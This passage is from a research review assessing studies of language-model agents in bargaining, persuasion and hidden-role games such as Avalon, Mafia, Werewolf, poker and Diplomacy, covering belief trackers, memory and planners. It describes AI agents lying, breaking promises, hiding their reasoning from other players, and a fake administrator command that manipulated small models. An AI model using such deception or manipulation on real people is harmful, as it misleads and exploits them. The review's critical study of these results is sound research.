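3. It cuts the weight of each candidate according to how far off that prediction was. A candidate that missed by 8% of the pot keeps about 61% of its weight, and one that missed by 24% keeps about 1%.
4. The new weighted average becomes the estimate.

This is Bayesian updating, which shifts belief towards the explanations that best predicted what happened. It can overreact, and in one case a single demand moved the estimate from 0.819 to 0.92. For an agent whose own factor is 0.9, the standard formula would then cut its opening demand from 69% of the pot to 47%, a large concession to an opponent that may just have been erratic. Arnold fixed this by averaging the new weights with the old ones, which count for three quarters after the first offer and gradually less after later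 ones. The same demand would then move the estimate only to about 0.84, and the agent would still ask for 65%.

### Removing the estimators

Arnold tested the estimators by replacing them with fixed starting assumptions and replaying the same simulated games. Each type of game was played 400 times against each of 11 scripted opponents. Without the estimators, the average bargaining score fell from 0.238 to 0.234 and the negotiation score fell from −0.251 to −0.262, which Arnold treats as noise. About half of the negotiation games had no price that both sides could accept, which would partly hide any benefit from the estimator. The persuasion score rose from 0.269 to 0.312 without the estimator.

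The component that Arnold removed from the persuasion game is used when the agent is the buyer, to estimate how far to trust the seller's recommendations. The ablation shows that a suspicious buyer missed out on good purchases. It provides very little evidence about whether modelling the buyer helps or hurts a seller's persuasion.

Arnold defends the component as insurance. Agents usually meet a given opponent only once or twice, so the trust estimate was deliberately cautious, which loses money when most opponents are harmless. In 102 live games, an earlier version of the agent sometimes bought again from sellers it had stopped trusting. Only 4.2% of those purchases were good products, compared with 76.3% of purchases from sellers it trusted.

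Those figures are good evidence that the estimate could distinguish honest sellers from dishonest ones. They don't show that the agent earned more overall by using it, and Arnold did not measure what each component contributed in live play. Removing the component raised the agent's score against all eleven scripted opponents, even the one that always recommended buying and the one that bluffed on half of its bad products.

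Scripted opponents are a weak test, though, and could overstate or understate the effect. Arnold wrote them, partly from behaviour seen in live games, and the average weights all eleven equally, regardless of how common each type is among real opponents. The scripted opponents also respond only to moves, not to the wording of messages, so the ablation can't detect influence through language.

Arnold's live games do include language, but their purchase rates can mislead. Buyers bought after 65.8% of the seller's messages that appealed to loyalty and 30.9% of those that appealed to care, but half of the "care" messages were honest advice not to buy. Among actual sales pitches the gap was about 19 percentage points, and even that can mislead because the agent had chosen its appeals according to what had worked before. Galat and Rizoiu (2026), in *How Far Can an Agent Push?*, randomly assigned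 the wording of sellers' messages in the same competition. More rhetorical messages sold 4.4 percentage points less than a plain template, a difference that could be chance.

### Knowing the population instead of the person

Other GLEE entrants gained more from statistics about opponents in general. Galat and Rizoiu's agents learned from recent games which prices people and programs tended to accept. In a randomised trial of 21,168 live negotiations, this raised their results by 7.1 percentile points, mostly in games where each side knew what the product was worth to the other. When they made a bargaining agent's estimates depend on the particular offer its opponent had just rejected, results fell by about 2 points, and they dropped the idea. They attribute the drop to data collected while opponents were becoming tougher.

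In *Beating the Pool, Not the Game*, Srivastava and Aqlan (2026) set their bargaining demands largely by what past players had got in the same position. Removing the rules based on those limits and past results lowered performance by the equivalent of 3 to 4 percentile points in replayed games. GLEE favours this approach because it scores agents relative to past players. Another effect that the researchers measured was about twice as large in replays as in live games.

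Deception didn't require a model of the individual buyer either, because a seller could work out from the terms of the game whether it would increase sales. In games where a buyer could follow every recommendation and still break even or better on average, Galat and Rizoiu's sellers sold 81% of products when they recommended all of them, good or bad, compared with 61% for honest sellers. In games where the odds were worse for the buyer, the same policy reduced sales by about 7 percentage points.

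### When a model of the other party pays

Writing down the other side's thoughts helps most when the account is correct and the system can act on it. *Beyond Successful Play* (Xie, Zhao and Wilson, 2026) tested these two conditions separately in a repeated game of hide-and-seek, where each player picks one of two options and one player tries to match while the other tries not to. The opponents were programs, so the researchers knew exactly what each one predicted. Giving GPT-5.4 those predictions raised how often it made the best available choice from 67% to 96%, over 54 decisions. When GPT-5.4 had to write down the opponent's predictions itself, its error was about twice that of always answering 50%.

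Requiring a model to write an estimate of its opponent's thinking before each move had mixed effects. GPT-5.4 scored 9 points more per 50-round match when it was hiding, but had no clear gain when it was seeking. Qwen2.5-32B seemed to play worse with the prompt against a simple opponent that repeated winning moves and changed losing ones. The model scored about 30 points less per match, although some of those runs also differed in other settings.

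These games involve no conversation, and the negotiation and dialogue experiments used models as the other party. The GLEE pool includes people, but the trials don't report results for them separately. The closest test with human targets is still the advice experiment by Sabour and colleagues. An instruction to take the user's perspective, combined with the list of tactics, produced no detectable gain there, but the study was small and could have missed one.

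## Belief trackers and memory in games of deception

In hidden-role games such as Avalon, Mafia and Werewolf, a few players secretly work against the rest. They win by lying about which side they are on, and everyone else wins by working out who is lying. A belief tracker could help either side, but only a dishonest player's results measure the ability to deceive, because an honest player who wins more often has become better at detecting deception.

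### A probability graph for finding liars

In *Bayesian Social Deduction with Graph-Informed Language Models*, Rahimirad, Gergerli and colleagues (2025) built an agent called GRAIL to play a simplified version of Avalon. The game has four Good players and two Evil players, and the Evil players know each other's roles. In each round a leader proposes a party for a quest, the players discuss it, and all six vote. If a majority approves, the party's members vote in secret on the quest, which fails if any of them votes to fail it. Good wins after three successful quests, and Evil wins after three failed ones or after five rejected proposals in a row.

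GRAIL's language model does the talking, and a separate program estimates who is Evil. The paper illustrates the reasoning required with a puzzle. Two of five players, Alice, Bob, Carol, Dave and Eve, are Evil. A quest by Alice and Bob failed, and so did a quest by Carol and Dave. The chances work out as follows:

1. There are ten possible Evil pairs, and each player belongs to four of them, so everyone starts at 40%.
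2. The first failure means that Alice or Bob is Evil, or both. The second means the same for Carol and Dave.
3. With only two Evil players, there must be exactly one in each party. That leaves four pairs: Alice and Carol, Alice and Dave, Bob and Carol, or Bob and Dave.
4. These four are equally likely, so Alice, Bob, Carol and Dave are each at 50% and Eve is at 0%.

Versions of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 with 8 and 70 billion parameters failed to rule out that Eve was Evil. The wrong answer printed in the paper gives each of the five players a 50% chance of being Evil, which implies an expected total of 2.5 Evil players.

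GRAIL makes such inferences with a factor graph, which links the unknown roles to the rules and the evidence. One link enforces the rule that exactly two players are Evil. Others come from a small neural network that estimates how suspicious each player's record of parties, votes and quests is. This neural network was trained on the moves, but not the chat, of about 100,000 human games. An algorithm then searches for the most likely set of roles given the rules and these estimates.

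The language model affects the estimates only by reading the chat and classifying whether suspicion of each player should rise, fall or stay the same. The program then adjusts that player's starting probability to match, using a small fixed amount for any rise or fall. If the amount were 10 points and the model raised suspicion of Alice because of her messages in the puzzle, her probability would rise to 60% and Bob's would drop to 40%. Eve's would stay at zero no matter what she said.

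The language model doesn't cast GRAIL's votes and can influence them only through these small shifts. After the first quest, a fixed rule approves a party only if every member is more likely Good than Evil according to the estimates. Several models in the negotiation and persuasion experiments had accurate information about the other side but failed to act on it. GRAIL avoids that failure by not leaving most of the actions to the model.

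### GRAIL's results against programs and people

Rahimirad and colleagues played teams of four identical Good agents against pairs of Evil ones, with 20 games per pairing. One of the rival agents was ReCon ("recursive contemplation"), a prompting scaffold from *Avalon's Game of Thoughts* (2023). With ReCon, the model drafts a thought and a message, then revises both after considering what the other players think and how they will take the message. The table shows how often the Good team won.

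| Good team | Against random Evil | Against ReCon | Against DeepSeek-R1 | Against o4-mini | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GRAIL | 95% | 45% | 70% | 90% | 75% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 90% | 35% | 70% | 90% | 71% |
| ReCon | 80% | 15% | 50% | 25% | 43% |
| o4-mini | 70% | 5% | 25% | 50% | about 40% |

GRAIL and ReCon both ran on GPT-4.1, so the scaffold accounts for the 32-point gap between them. GRAIL's lead over DeepSeek-R1 was three wins in 80 games, which is not statistically significant. GRAIL used less computation, generating about 4,000 tokens (pieces of words) per game compared with about 45,000 for the reasoning agents.

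In the ablation, GRAIL won 75% of its games using the graph alone, even with the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1. Using the chat judgements alone, results fell sharply as the model got smaller. The full system did best at every size. But the 8-billion-parameter model's chat judgements were poor enough that giving them more weight lowered the accuracy score of GRAIL's beliefs from 0.89 to 0.76. With the 405-billion-parameter version, the score stayed between 0.88 and 0.90 regardless of the weight.

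The fixed voting rule may also have made GRAIL harder to persuade. When a plain agent ran on Llama instead of DeepSeek-R1, it won less often with the 405-billion-parameter model than with the 70-billion one. According to Rahimirad and colleagues, the larger model kept agreeing when Evil players asked to join the party.

An agent that knew who the liars were helped its team little when its teammates didn't know. A single GRAIL agent on a team with three ReCon agents raised the average win rate only from 20% to 23%, while two GRAIL agents raised it to 43% and three to 65%. One vote changes little under majority voting, but Rahimirad and colleagues also acknowledge that GRAIL often fails to explain its reasoning persuasively.

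They then tested GRAIL with 44 students, who didn't know that any players were programs. In each game, two students played Evil, and one played Good alongside three agents. The Good side won 10 of 15 games with GRAIL (67%) and 4 of 15 with o4-mini (27%). The difference fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.054). The researchers used o4-mini, the weaker of the two reasoning models in the earlier games, because DeepSeek-R1's service was slow and unreliable. Students rated GRAIL's comments as more helpful than those of human Good players.

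These results all measure how well agents detect deception. GRAIL never played Evil, and its tracker would be of little use to an Evil player, who knows everyone's side from the start. A deceiver needs to know what the other players believe about the deceiver. Rahimirad and colleagues call this second-order reasoning and leave it to future work.

### Poker players with and without a notebook

A poker player who notices that an opponent folds under pressure can target that opponent with bluffs. In *Readable Minds*, Lin and Hou (2026) tested whether language models do this. In each session, three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 played up to 100 hands of Texas Hold'em against one another. Lin and Hou varied whether agents had a file for keeping notes between hands and whether their prompt included advice on poker strategy. They ran five sessions for each of the four combinations.

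Lin and Hou separated simple bluffs, meaning raises with a weak hand, from bluffs an agent made because its beliefs about an opponent led it to expect a fold. In one example, an agent noted that "Doyle folds to aggression on the turn" and later forced a fold by raising three times with a poor hand.

| Additions | Hands with an opponent-based bluff | Hands with a simple bluff | Final gap between richest and poorest player |
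| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Memory and advice | 18.2% | 25.0% | 45,246 chips |
| Memory only | 11.6% | 16.4% | 38,104 chips |
| Advice only | 0% | 14.0% | 22,535 chips |
| Neither | 0% | 19.8% | 21,891 chips |

One study concludes that memory is both necessary and sufficient for behaviour that resembles theory of mind. *Confident at the moment of action* (2026) cites it as evidence that such opponent modelling emerges only with persistent memory.

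The experiment can't establish that memory is necessary, because the main measure depends on the notes themselves. Claude Sonnet rated the memory files from 0, for no mention of a particular opponent, to 5, for reasoning about the opponent's view of the agent. Agents without memory were told not to create any files, so they could hardly score above 0, whatever they had worked out about the other players during the session. The same problem probably affects the count of bluffs, because a bluff needed a reason to count as opponent-based, and the notes were the obvious place to find one.

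Lin and Hou report a perfect separation between sessions with and without memory (p = 0.008), which is the lowest p-value the test can give when it compares five sessions with five. This doesn't rule out the scoring rule as the cause, because a separation produced by the rule would give the same p-value. GPT-4o rerated a sample of the files and mostly agreed with Claude, which shows that the two models read the notes alike but not that agents without notes had no picture of their opponents.

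The claim that memory is sufficient has a different weakness. Agents without poker advice were told to "track opponents", so those with memory had both a place to keep notes and an instruction to watch the other players. Lin and Hou acknowledge that being allowed to write files may itself have encouraged agents to reflect, and they suggest adding a condition in which agents reflect on their opponents but can't save their reflections.

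Memory did change how the agents played, on a measure that doesn't involve notes. Before the shared cards appeared, agents with memory and advice followed a standard cautious strategy in 67% of decisions, compared with 79% for agents with advice alone. Lin and Hou interpret the departures as attempts to exploit particular opponents. But the agents might just have been playing more loosely, since the cautious strategy suits a full table and good players play many more of their hands in a three-player game.

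The results don't show whether memory made players better at poker, because all three players at a table had the same additions and no agent with notes faced one without. A wider gap in chips could mean that one player was exploiting the others, but the difference between 45,246 and 22,535 was not significant (p = 0.15). The larger figure also exceeds the three players' combined starting total of 30,000 chips, so either players could buy more or the figure is wrong.

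The notes' labels for opponents, such as "aggressive", were also only about as accurate as guessing. Of 56 labels, 55.4% matched the direction in which the opponent actually differed from the rest of the table. Stronger labels did tend to go to players whose behaviour was more unusual (r = 0.36). The players were copies of one model, so there were few real differences to notice.

In the bidding games of *Evolving Deception* (2026), explicit permission to deceive raised the density of GPT-5's deception from 0.64 to 0.78 but did not improve its win rate. In longer games, the better performers among models that don't reason at length won 66% of the time with permission to deceive and 80% when the instructions didn't mention deception.

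### Remembering opponents from one game to the next

*Trust, Lies, and Long Memories* (Ellawela, 2026) gave both sides in Avalon a memory that lasted across games. Agents running on GPT-5.1 learned everyone's role at the end of each game, wrote a short assessment of themselves and of each other player, and received these notes in later games. This version of Avalon includes Merlin, a Good player who knows who most or all of the Evil players are. If Good completes three quests, Evil can still win by identifying Merlin.

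Reputations formed when the same five agents played 50 games together. Ellawela measured reputation by counting the favourable words in the notes after 20 games. Over the next 30 games, the two players with the best reputations had 46% more places on approved teams than the two with the worst. This comparison covers only four players and doesn't separate the effect of reputation from the effect of whatever earned it.

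In their notes, the agents called Bob "straightforward" 27 times after games in which he was Good and never after games in which he was Evil. They already knew his role when they wrote the notes, so this is no evidence that they could have told he was Evil during play.

A comparison in the paper's appendix is more useful for judging how memory affects deceivers. Ellawela ran ten games with memory and ten without at each table size from five to ten players. Evil won less often with memory at four of the six sizes, equally often at one and more often at one. Overall, Evil won 40 of 60 games with memory and 48 of 60 without. This 13-percentage-point difference could be chance, but there is no sign here that shared memory helps liars. A player who remembers past games can recognise both trustworthy habits and tricks that worked last time.

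Extra computing time had a clearer effect on the style of deception. Evil players can build trust by letting early quests succeed, then sabotage later ones. They did this in 9 of 12 games when GPT-5.1 was on a medium or high reasoning setting, and in none of the six matched games on the low setting. They also did it in 36% of a larger set of games on the low setting, so the zero was partly luck. Evil players had instructions in their prompt to deceive and to appear trustworthy. Ellawela doesn't report whether delaying sabotage won more games.

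### Agent design and model choice in a large competition

*MINDGAMES* (2026) reports on a NeurIPS 2025 competition in which 944 agents from 76 teams played one another in four games. The competition is unrelated to the MindGames persuasion task. One of the games was Secret Mafia, in which two of the six players were Mafia members. One division allowed only open models with under 9 billion parameters, and the other had no limit.

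Several teams measured what each addition contributed. These are win rates in the teams' own tests of Mafia agents, against different sets of opponents.

| Model and change | All games | Honest side | Mafia side |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5-mini: minimal prompt, then one agent to estimate roles and another to act | 15% → 70% | 8.3% → 75% | 25% → 62.5% |
| GPT-5-nano: simple reasoning loop, then tracked beliefs, goals and plans, plus lessons from past games | 52% → 78% | 16% → 60% | 88–96% throughout |
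| Qwen3-8B: refined prompt, then added memory and deduction | 25% → 16.7% | – | – |
| Qwen3-8B: the same memory, then fine-tuning to use it | 16.7% → 45% | – | – |

The first row shows the largest uplift from a belief tracker in any of these games, with the model unchanged. But hand-written strategy tips had already raised the win rate from 15% to 31.6%, so the tracker and the division of labour account for at most the remaining 38 points. The percentages are also consistent with samples of only 20 games per version.

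The third row shows the opposite effect. The organisers conclude that memory and reasoning modules often make models perform worse if they haven't been trained to use them. A second team using Qwen3-8B also found that its agent did worse when it could carry notes from turn to turn. The drop from 25% to 16.7% is weak evidence by itself, because the figures are consistent with about 60 games per version, and with so few games a gap that size could easily be chance. The conclusion is more believable because two teams had similar results, and because it matches the experiment in which untrained persuaders gained almost nothing from estimates of a listener's views. GPT-5-mini evidently could use its tracker without training, so the problem may be limited to small models.

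Design mattered at least as much as model choice in the competition's other track, which combined three games without hidden roles. An 8-billion-parameter Qwen model trained by reinforcement learning won the division with no size limit, with a rating of 38.0. GPT-5 with prompts written for each game scored 37.1, and another team's entry, which used GPT-5 directly, scored 34.2. The winner's advantage came from training, so it doesn't count as uplift from a scaffold. The two GPT-5 entries come closest to testing the effect of prompts, and they differ by about three points.

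Rankings in Secret Mafia itself are much less informative. Half the games in the final stage contained at least one invalid move, and games that ended early because of errors lasted fewer than three turns on average. The top agent in the small-model division played 130 games, and an opponent made an error in 129 of them. Its rating reflects its ability to stay in the game while others broke the rules more than its ability to lie or catch liars. *Revac* (2026), whose agent won the Mafia division with no size limit, attributes the win to a graph of who had accused or defended whom and a module that chose a tone of voice. Because of the invalid moves, the ranking is poor evidence for this explanation. The explanation may be right, but the paper's comparison of versions of the agent used 13 prepared scenarios rather than win rates.

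### Do trackers help deceivers as much as detectors?

In the competition, the villagers, who are the honest side, gained more than the Mafia. With GPT-5-mini, the villagers' win rate rose by 67 percentage points and the Mafia's by 38, equal to 73% and 50% of the games that the bare version lost. The organisers describe these gains as ninefold and 2.5-fold improvements, which exaggerates the contrast because the villagers started so low. If there were 20 games, the Mafia went from two wins in eight to five. The GPT-5-nano agent already won about nine in ten of its games as Mafia, so no scaffold could have added much there.

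Lying is the easier task for models in these games, so a scaffold has less to improve. In a Werewolf test in *Confident at the moment of action*, werewolves made deceptive statements on 31% of their turns, and other players' judgements of who was being deceptive were only about 52% accurate. Without a tracker, GPT-4o deceived about as well as people did in *Hidden in Plain Text* (Kao, Vats and Davis, 2026). Kao, Vats and Davis gave GPT-4o agents simple role prompts for Mafia, then had GPT-4-Turbo read the transcripts and name the two Mafia members. GPT-4-Turbo got at least one right 52% of the time, compared with 59% for games between people.

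Kao and colleagues conclude that the models deceived better than people did, but a gap of that size could arise by chance in samples of 35 and 28 games. The models also wrote about 110 words per message, while the people wrote about six. Rahimirad and colleagues conclude the opposite, because GRAIL's estimates stayed less certain for human Evil players than for artificial ones.

Comparing the two roles properly requires giving the same tracker to each side in turn. Gao, Yang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Auditing Belief-Conditioned LLM Agents in Hidden-Information Social Deduction Games*, using Werewolf games with three werewolves among nine players. A program outside the model tracked the probabilities of each player's role and added them to the agents' prompts. When both sides had these probabilities, the good side won 39% of 200 games, up from 20.5% without them.

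Giving the beliefs only to the werewolves helped the good side more than giving them only to the good side did. Taken at face value, the tracker made the deceivers worse. This is surprising because werewolves know their teammates but not which villagers have special powers, so the tracker should have been of some use to them. Agents followed the belief-based recommendations only about 21% of the time, and Gao and colleagues treat the gain as an association with no established cause. One guess is that the extra text changed how the werewolves talked or distracted them from hiding.

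The best evidence that a scaffold can help deceivers comes from ReCon. In the GRAIL experiment, the Evil pair running ReCon won 75% of its 80 games against four Good teams, compared with 46% for DeepSeek-R1 and 36% for o4-mini. ReCon was poor at detecting deception but the strongest at deceiving. It is also the scaffold that has the model consider how others will take its words, which fits the idea that deceivers need second-order beliefs. However, ReCon ran on GPT-4.1, which never played Evil without a scaffold, so the result could be due to the model instead. A simple way to settle this would be to remove only the step about other players' reactions and rerun the games.

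A private space for reasoning is a simpler addition than a belief tracker and may help a deceiver more. One competition team found that its basic Qwen3-8B agent often gave away its role in public messages when it played Mafia. The team had the model write its private reasoning in a marked block, and a program passed on only the public part. This stopped the leaks, and the agent finished second in its division without any fine-tuning. Reasoning models now have such a private space built in. Several teams also reported that their models were reluctant to lie outright as Mafia, and more information about the other players would not fix that.

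Hidden-role games may also understate how much a tracker could help a deceiver in other settings. A werewolf starts out knowing which players are on its side, while the villagers have to infer this. A fraudster lacks much of the relevant information, such as what the target owns, fears and already suspects. In the MindGames task, o3 persuaded a program far more often when it could see the program's information and preferences. None of the hidden-role experiments gave a deceiver a tracker for that kind of information.

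## Planning several moves ahead in Diplomacy and persuasive dialogue

A planner uses lookahead to choose what to do or say before the language model writes its message. The best-known example is Cicero, which Meta built in 2022 to play the board game Diplomacy.

In Diplomacy, seven players command the armies and fleets of European powers and compete for 34 supply centres. Anyone who gains 18 wins outright. Before each turn, players negotiate in private, and then all submit their orders at once. A unit often needs support from another player's unit to take a territory, so players need allies, but the rules don't force anyone to keep a promise.

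### How Cicero chose its moves and messages

Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy by combining language models*, describe a planning program that steers a language model with 2.7 billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards. It works in a loop:

1. Cicero predicts every player's orders from the board and the conversations so far.
2. It chooses its own orders as the best response to those predictions.
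3. It turns this plan into an intent, which lists the orders Cicero means to give and the orders it wants the recipient to give. For the recipient, it considers only orders that are likely or that would benefit them, and picks the ones that help Cicero most.
4. The language model writes messages that fit the intent. If Cicero means to enter Bulgaria with the recipient's help, the message might ask for support there.
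5. Filters discard messages that make no sense, contradict the intent or would weaken Cicero's position.

Cicero recalculates its intents every time it sends or receives a message.

The predictions in the first step balance what people usually do against what would benefit them. An order's new probability is proportional to τ × e^(Q/λ), where τ is the probability based on human games and the conversation, and Q is the order's value to that player. A larger λ keeps the prediction closer to τ. Suppose England promises to withdraw a fleet, and τ is 80% for withdrawing and 20% for attacking. If attacking is worth 0.1 more to England and λ is 0.1, the chance of an attack rises to 40%. If λ is 0.02, it rises to 97%. The full system repeats this calculation because the value of each order depends on what everyone else does. Cicero can therefore discount promises that a player would gain by breaking,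 without having to classify them as lies.

### Results against people

Cicero played 40 games in an anonymous online league against 82 people, who did not know that one of their opponents was a program. Its average score was 25.8%, compared with 12.4% for its opponents. It ranked in the top 10% of participants who played more than one game.

These games don't show how much the scaffolding helped, because Bakhtin and colleagues entered only the full system. They did test some components separately, by having experts rate unfiltered messages written for 126 game situations.

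| Version | Consistent with the board | Consistent with the plan | Notably high quality |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dialogue model alone | 61.9% | 76.2% | 20.6% |
| With the state of the board | 84.1% | 83.3% | 29.4% |
| With the board and intents | 87.3% | 92.9% | 37.3% |

Intents made messages match the plan more often. The eight-point gain in high-quality messages could be due to chance, because so few situations were tested. Cicero also uses a filter that estimates how a message will affect its position. In a separate test, experts preferred the messages this filter accepted to those it rejected 62% of the time. None of these tests measured whether the other player agreed to anything.

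Cicero is weak evidence about what a scaffold that takes little effort to build can do. Its dialogue model learned from 40,408 human games containing 12.9 million messages, and its planner needed extensive self-play training. A fraudster could not quickly build the same thing for phone calls, because they have no fixed list of legal moves and no public archive of scored games.

### Did Cicero win by talking or by playing?

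Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, ran 24 more games, each with two to four people and copies of Cicero in the other seats. Cicero won 20, but it held 99 of the 168 seats and would have won about 14 if it had been no better than the people.

Before each negotiation, the human players entered the orders they planned to give, and the researchers logged Cicero's plans. An attempt at persuasion counted as successful if the recipient gave an order that the sender had suggested and the recipient had not planned. The researchers also counted broken commitments, where a player agreed to give an order and then didn't.

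| Sender and recipient | Persuasion attempts that succeeded | Messages with a broken commitment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Person to person | 21.1% | 1.5% |
| Cicero to person | 10.9% | 0.76% |
| Person to Cicero | 8.6% | 1.2% |
| Cicero to Cicero | 7.0% | 0.57% |

People and Cicero each tried to persuade in about 8% of their messages. Cicero was therefore about half as persuasive as people were, and it also broke fewer commitments. The figures for broken commitments in the second column are rough, because about half of those the software flagged were false alarms.

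People nevertheless marked 14.4% of Cicero's messages as lies, compared with 7.1% of messages from other people. They also admitted to lying more often to Cicero. The paper gives the rates as 3.7% to Cicero and 0.6% to other people, but it divides both counts by all the messages that people sent. The rates are about 5% and 2% when each count is divided by the messages sent to that kind of recipient.

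This distrust makes the persuasion results harder to interpret. The players knew a program was taking part and became better at identifying it as each game went on. Some may have rejected good suggestions because they came from a machine. Players in the original league didn't have that reason to reject Cicero's suggestions, so it may have been more persuasive there.

Wongkamjan and colleagues also had Cicero play 180 games against itself. In each game, only three of the seven copies could send messages. These were in ordinary language, reduced to game actions, or drawn at random from old games. Copies in the best condition gained only 0.2 supply centres over those sending random messages (95% interval −0.5 to 0.9), while playing as France instead of Russia added 2.8.

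Wongkamjan and colleagues conclude that Cicero won by strategy. Most of the evidence supports this, as does the success of Diplodocus, Meta's agent for a version of the game without messages. In *AI Finds A Way* (2026), the professional player Zijlstra, one of Cicero's developers, credits Diplodocus with raising the level of play in that version. But copies of Cicero were the hardest players to persuade, so games between them probably understate the value of talking to people. A better test would pit a silent Cicero against people who can talk to one another.

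### General models with a Diplomacy harness

Newer language models can play the full game without special training if a scaffold describes the board in text. Duffy, Paech and colleagues built one in *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025) that lists each unit's surroundings, the nearest enemies and the legal moves. It also keeps a private diary and a rating of each relationship from enemy to ally. Games with a 24-billion-parameter model cost about $1 each, so this scaffold is much closer than Cicero to something a third party could add cheaply.

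Small models often wasted turns by ordering their units to hold, or stay in place. The researchers rewrote the prompt in three steps, from setting priorities for attacks to telling the model that holding never wins. The share of orders from Mistral-Small, a 24-billion-parameter model, that were holds fell from 58.9% to 45.8%, then 40.8%, then 24.1%. With the final prompt, another small model, Devstral-Small, won nine of ten games as France, up from three of ten before. A gain that large is unlikely to be chance, even with ten games per version.

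Prompt changes also affected play in tests that replayed the same turn many times. Models gave more successful orders when the prompt repeated the legal moves in a short list. Adding an explanation of support orders with 12 examples helped too, though mostly with ordinary moves. Removing the history of past orders, which models tended to copy, also helped, so this is another case in which more memory made a small model perform worse.

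These changes were aimed at orders, not at negotiation. A separate experiment tested persuasion by having one model play Turkey against six powers played by Mistral-Small, all of which considered Turkey an enemy. Turkey's prompt named a method, such as reason, a sincere apology or lying. Lies improved a relationship in 11% of attempts, while a fake administrator's command to obey succeeded in 31%. In the 2026 conference version, Duffy and colleagues add that the results for appeals to reason, empathy and fairness were statistically compatible with no effect. Every prompt named a method, so the experiment can't show how much naming one adds. Tricking a small model with a fake command is also weak evidence of an ability to persuade people.

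Duffy and colleagues used GPT-4o to find promises and check whether the next orders matched them. Four models each played France in eight games, and the overall share of promises they broke ranged from 35% to 51% by model.

| Type of promise | Share broken, lowest to highest model |
| --- | --- |
| To stay neutral | 10–30% |
| Not to attack, or to help defend | 19–49% |
| To join an attack | 60–78% |
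| To support another unit | 66–76% |

The researchers call these betrayals and interpret the pattern as the models recognizing which promises would be most disadvantageous to keep. Confusion could explain part of the pattern, because failing to act counted as breaking a promise and support orders are the orders models most often get wrong. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* reports a similar problem in simpler games, where nine leading models broke announced promises in about 57% of scenarios. Most of those models showed no sign in their written reasoning that they had noticed.

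Breaking promises did not clearly help, either. The online publication Every organised games between models and reported in *We Made Top AI Models Compete in a Game of Diplomacy* (2025) that the most successful ones learned to lie and betray. But in Duffy and colleagues' tests, Kimi-K2 broke the most promises and Gemini 2.5 Flash the fewest, and their game scores were nearly the same (40.6 and 39.5). The researchers compared promise-keeping between models but not between prompts, so it is unknown whether the prompt that made Devstral-Small win also made it less honest.

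### Searching a tree of possible conversations

An ordinary persuasive conversation has no board, so a planner has to search through possible things to say. *Prompt-Based Monte-Carlo Tree Search for Goal-Oriented Dialogue Policy Planning* (Yu, Chen and Yu, 2023) introduced GDP-Zero, which does this search using only prompts. Unlike ToMAgent, GDP-Zero simulates future turns during the conversation.

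The same language model suggests the next step, writes the persuader's message, plays the listener and estimates how well the persuasion is going. To make the estimate, the program adds a question asking whether the listener would donate to charity and has the model answer it ten times as the listener. The score is the average of the ten answers, counting a refusal as −1, a negative reaction as −0.5, a neutral one as 0, a positive one as 0.5 and an agreement to donate as 1.

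To decide which step to explore next, the program gives each one a priority:

priority = average score so far + √(total visits) ÷ (1 + visits to this step)

The second term favours steps the program has rarely tried. Suppose a listener says she doesn't know where her money would go. The program considers either explaining how the charity spends donations or telling a story about a child the charity had helped. The scores below are invented.

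| Simulation | Priority of explaining | Priority of the story | Path explored | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | Explain (tie broken at random) | 0.35 |
| 2 | 0.35 + 0.50 = 0.85 | 0 + 1.00 = 1.00 | Story | −0.10 |
| 3 | 0.35 + 0.71 = 1.06 | −0.10 + 0.71 = 0.61 | Explain, then ask for a small gift | 0.45 |
| 4 | 0.40 + 0.58 = 0.98 | −0.10 + 0.87 = 0.77 | Explain, then tell the story | 0.25 |

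After four simulations, the tree looks like this:

- Explain: three visits, average score 0.35
  - then ask for a small gift: 0.45
  - then tell the story: 0.25
- Tell the story: one visit, score −0.10

GDP-Zero chooses the step with the most visits, which here is explaining, and sends the version of the explanation that scored best in the simulations. The tree stores kinds of steps instead of exact sentences, and the program often generates new wording when it returns to a step, so one odd simulated reply can't spoil everything that follows it.

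### What GDP-Zero added

Yu and colleagues tested GDP-Zero with the 2023 version of ChatGPT on conversations about donating to Save the Children. ChatGPT also acted as the judge, comparing replies written with and without planning. With ten simulations per reply, it chose the planned reply 50.9% of the time, no better than chance. With 50 simulations the figure was 59.3%, but each reply took about 12 minutes. Changing a setting that encourages exploration raised the ten-simulation figure to 57.8%. The judge also tended to choose longer replies.

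The researchers then had crowdworkers talk to the chatbots, with GDP-Zero planning each reply using ten simulations, which took about 35 seconds. The 40 people who talked to GDP-Zero put their probability of donating at 0.79 on average, compared with 0.73 for the 35 who talked to plain ChatGPT. The margin of error on that difference is about 17 percentage points, so the result is compatible with no effect or a large one. The two groups differed more clearly in their ratings of how much the chatbot had increased their intention to donate (4.30 out of 5 for GDP-Zero and 3.77 for ChatGPT).

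People also rated GDP-Zero as less manipulative (2.29 against 2.96) and more convincing (4.38 against 4.10). The paper marks both differences as highly significant, but the printed averages and spreads suggest weaker evidence for groups this small. The ratings at least show no sign that planning made the chatbot seem more manipulative.

GDP-Zero sends the best of several wordings of a reply, so part of any gain may come from this selection rather than from lookahead. In an ablation, removing the selection step made the replies less persuasive to the judge. The study had no control that generated the same number of drafts and picked one without simulating how the conversation would continue.

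### Newer planners and their imagined listeners

In *A General Highly Accurate Online Planning Method Integrating Large Language Models*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) replaced the search tree with repeated simulations of whole conversations. After each round, their planner makes the steps from the best simulation more likely in the next round. A deeper version nests one set of simulations inside another. They tested the planner on GPT-4o-mini and had an older OpenAI model compare its replies in conversations about charity with ChatGPT's.

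| Planner | Judge preferred it to ChatGPT | Run time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GDP-Zero | 58.7% | 636 seconds |
| New planner, one level | 68.6% | 239 seconds |
| New planner, two levels | 77.5% | 1,039 seconds |

The judge measured large gains, but no one talked to the planner live. Human annotators only compared transcripts from the one-level and two-level versions, so their preference for the two-level version doesn't show how much planning improves a bare model.

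In the tests on bargaining, tutoring and emotional support, the planner had another advantage because it rehearsed with the same model that played the user in the test. A person would be much harder to predict. The tests were also very easy for some systems that used planning. A model with only 0.6 billion parameters succeeded in every tutoring conversation, usually after a single turn.

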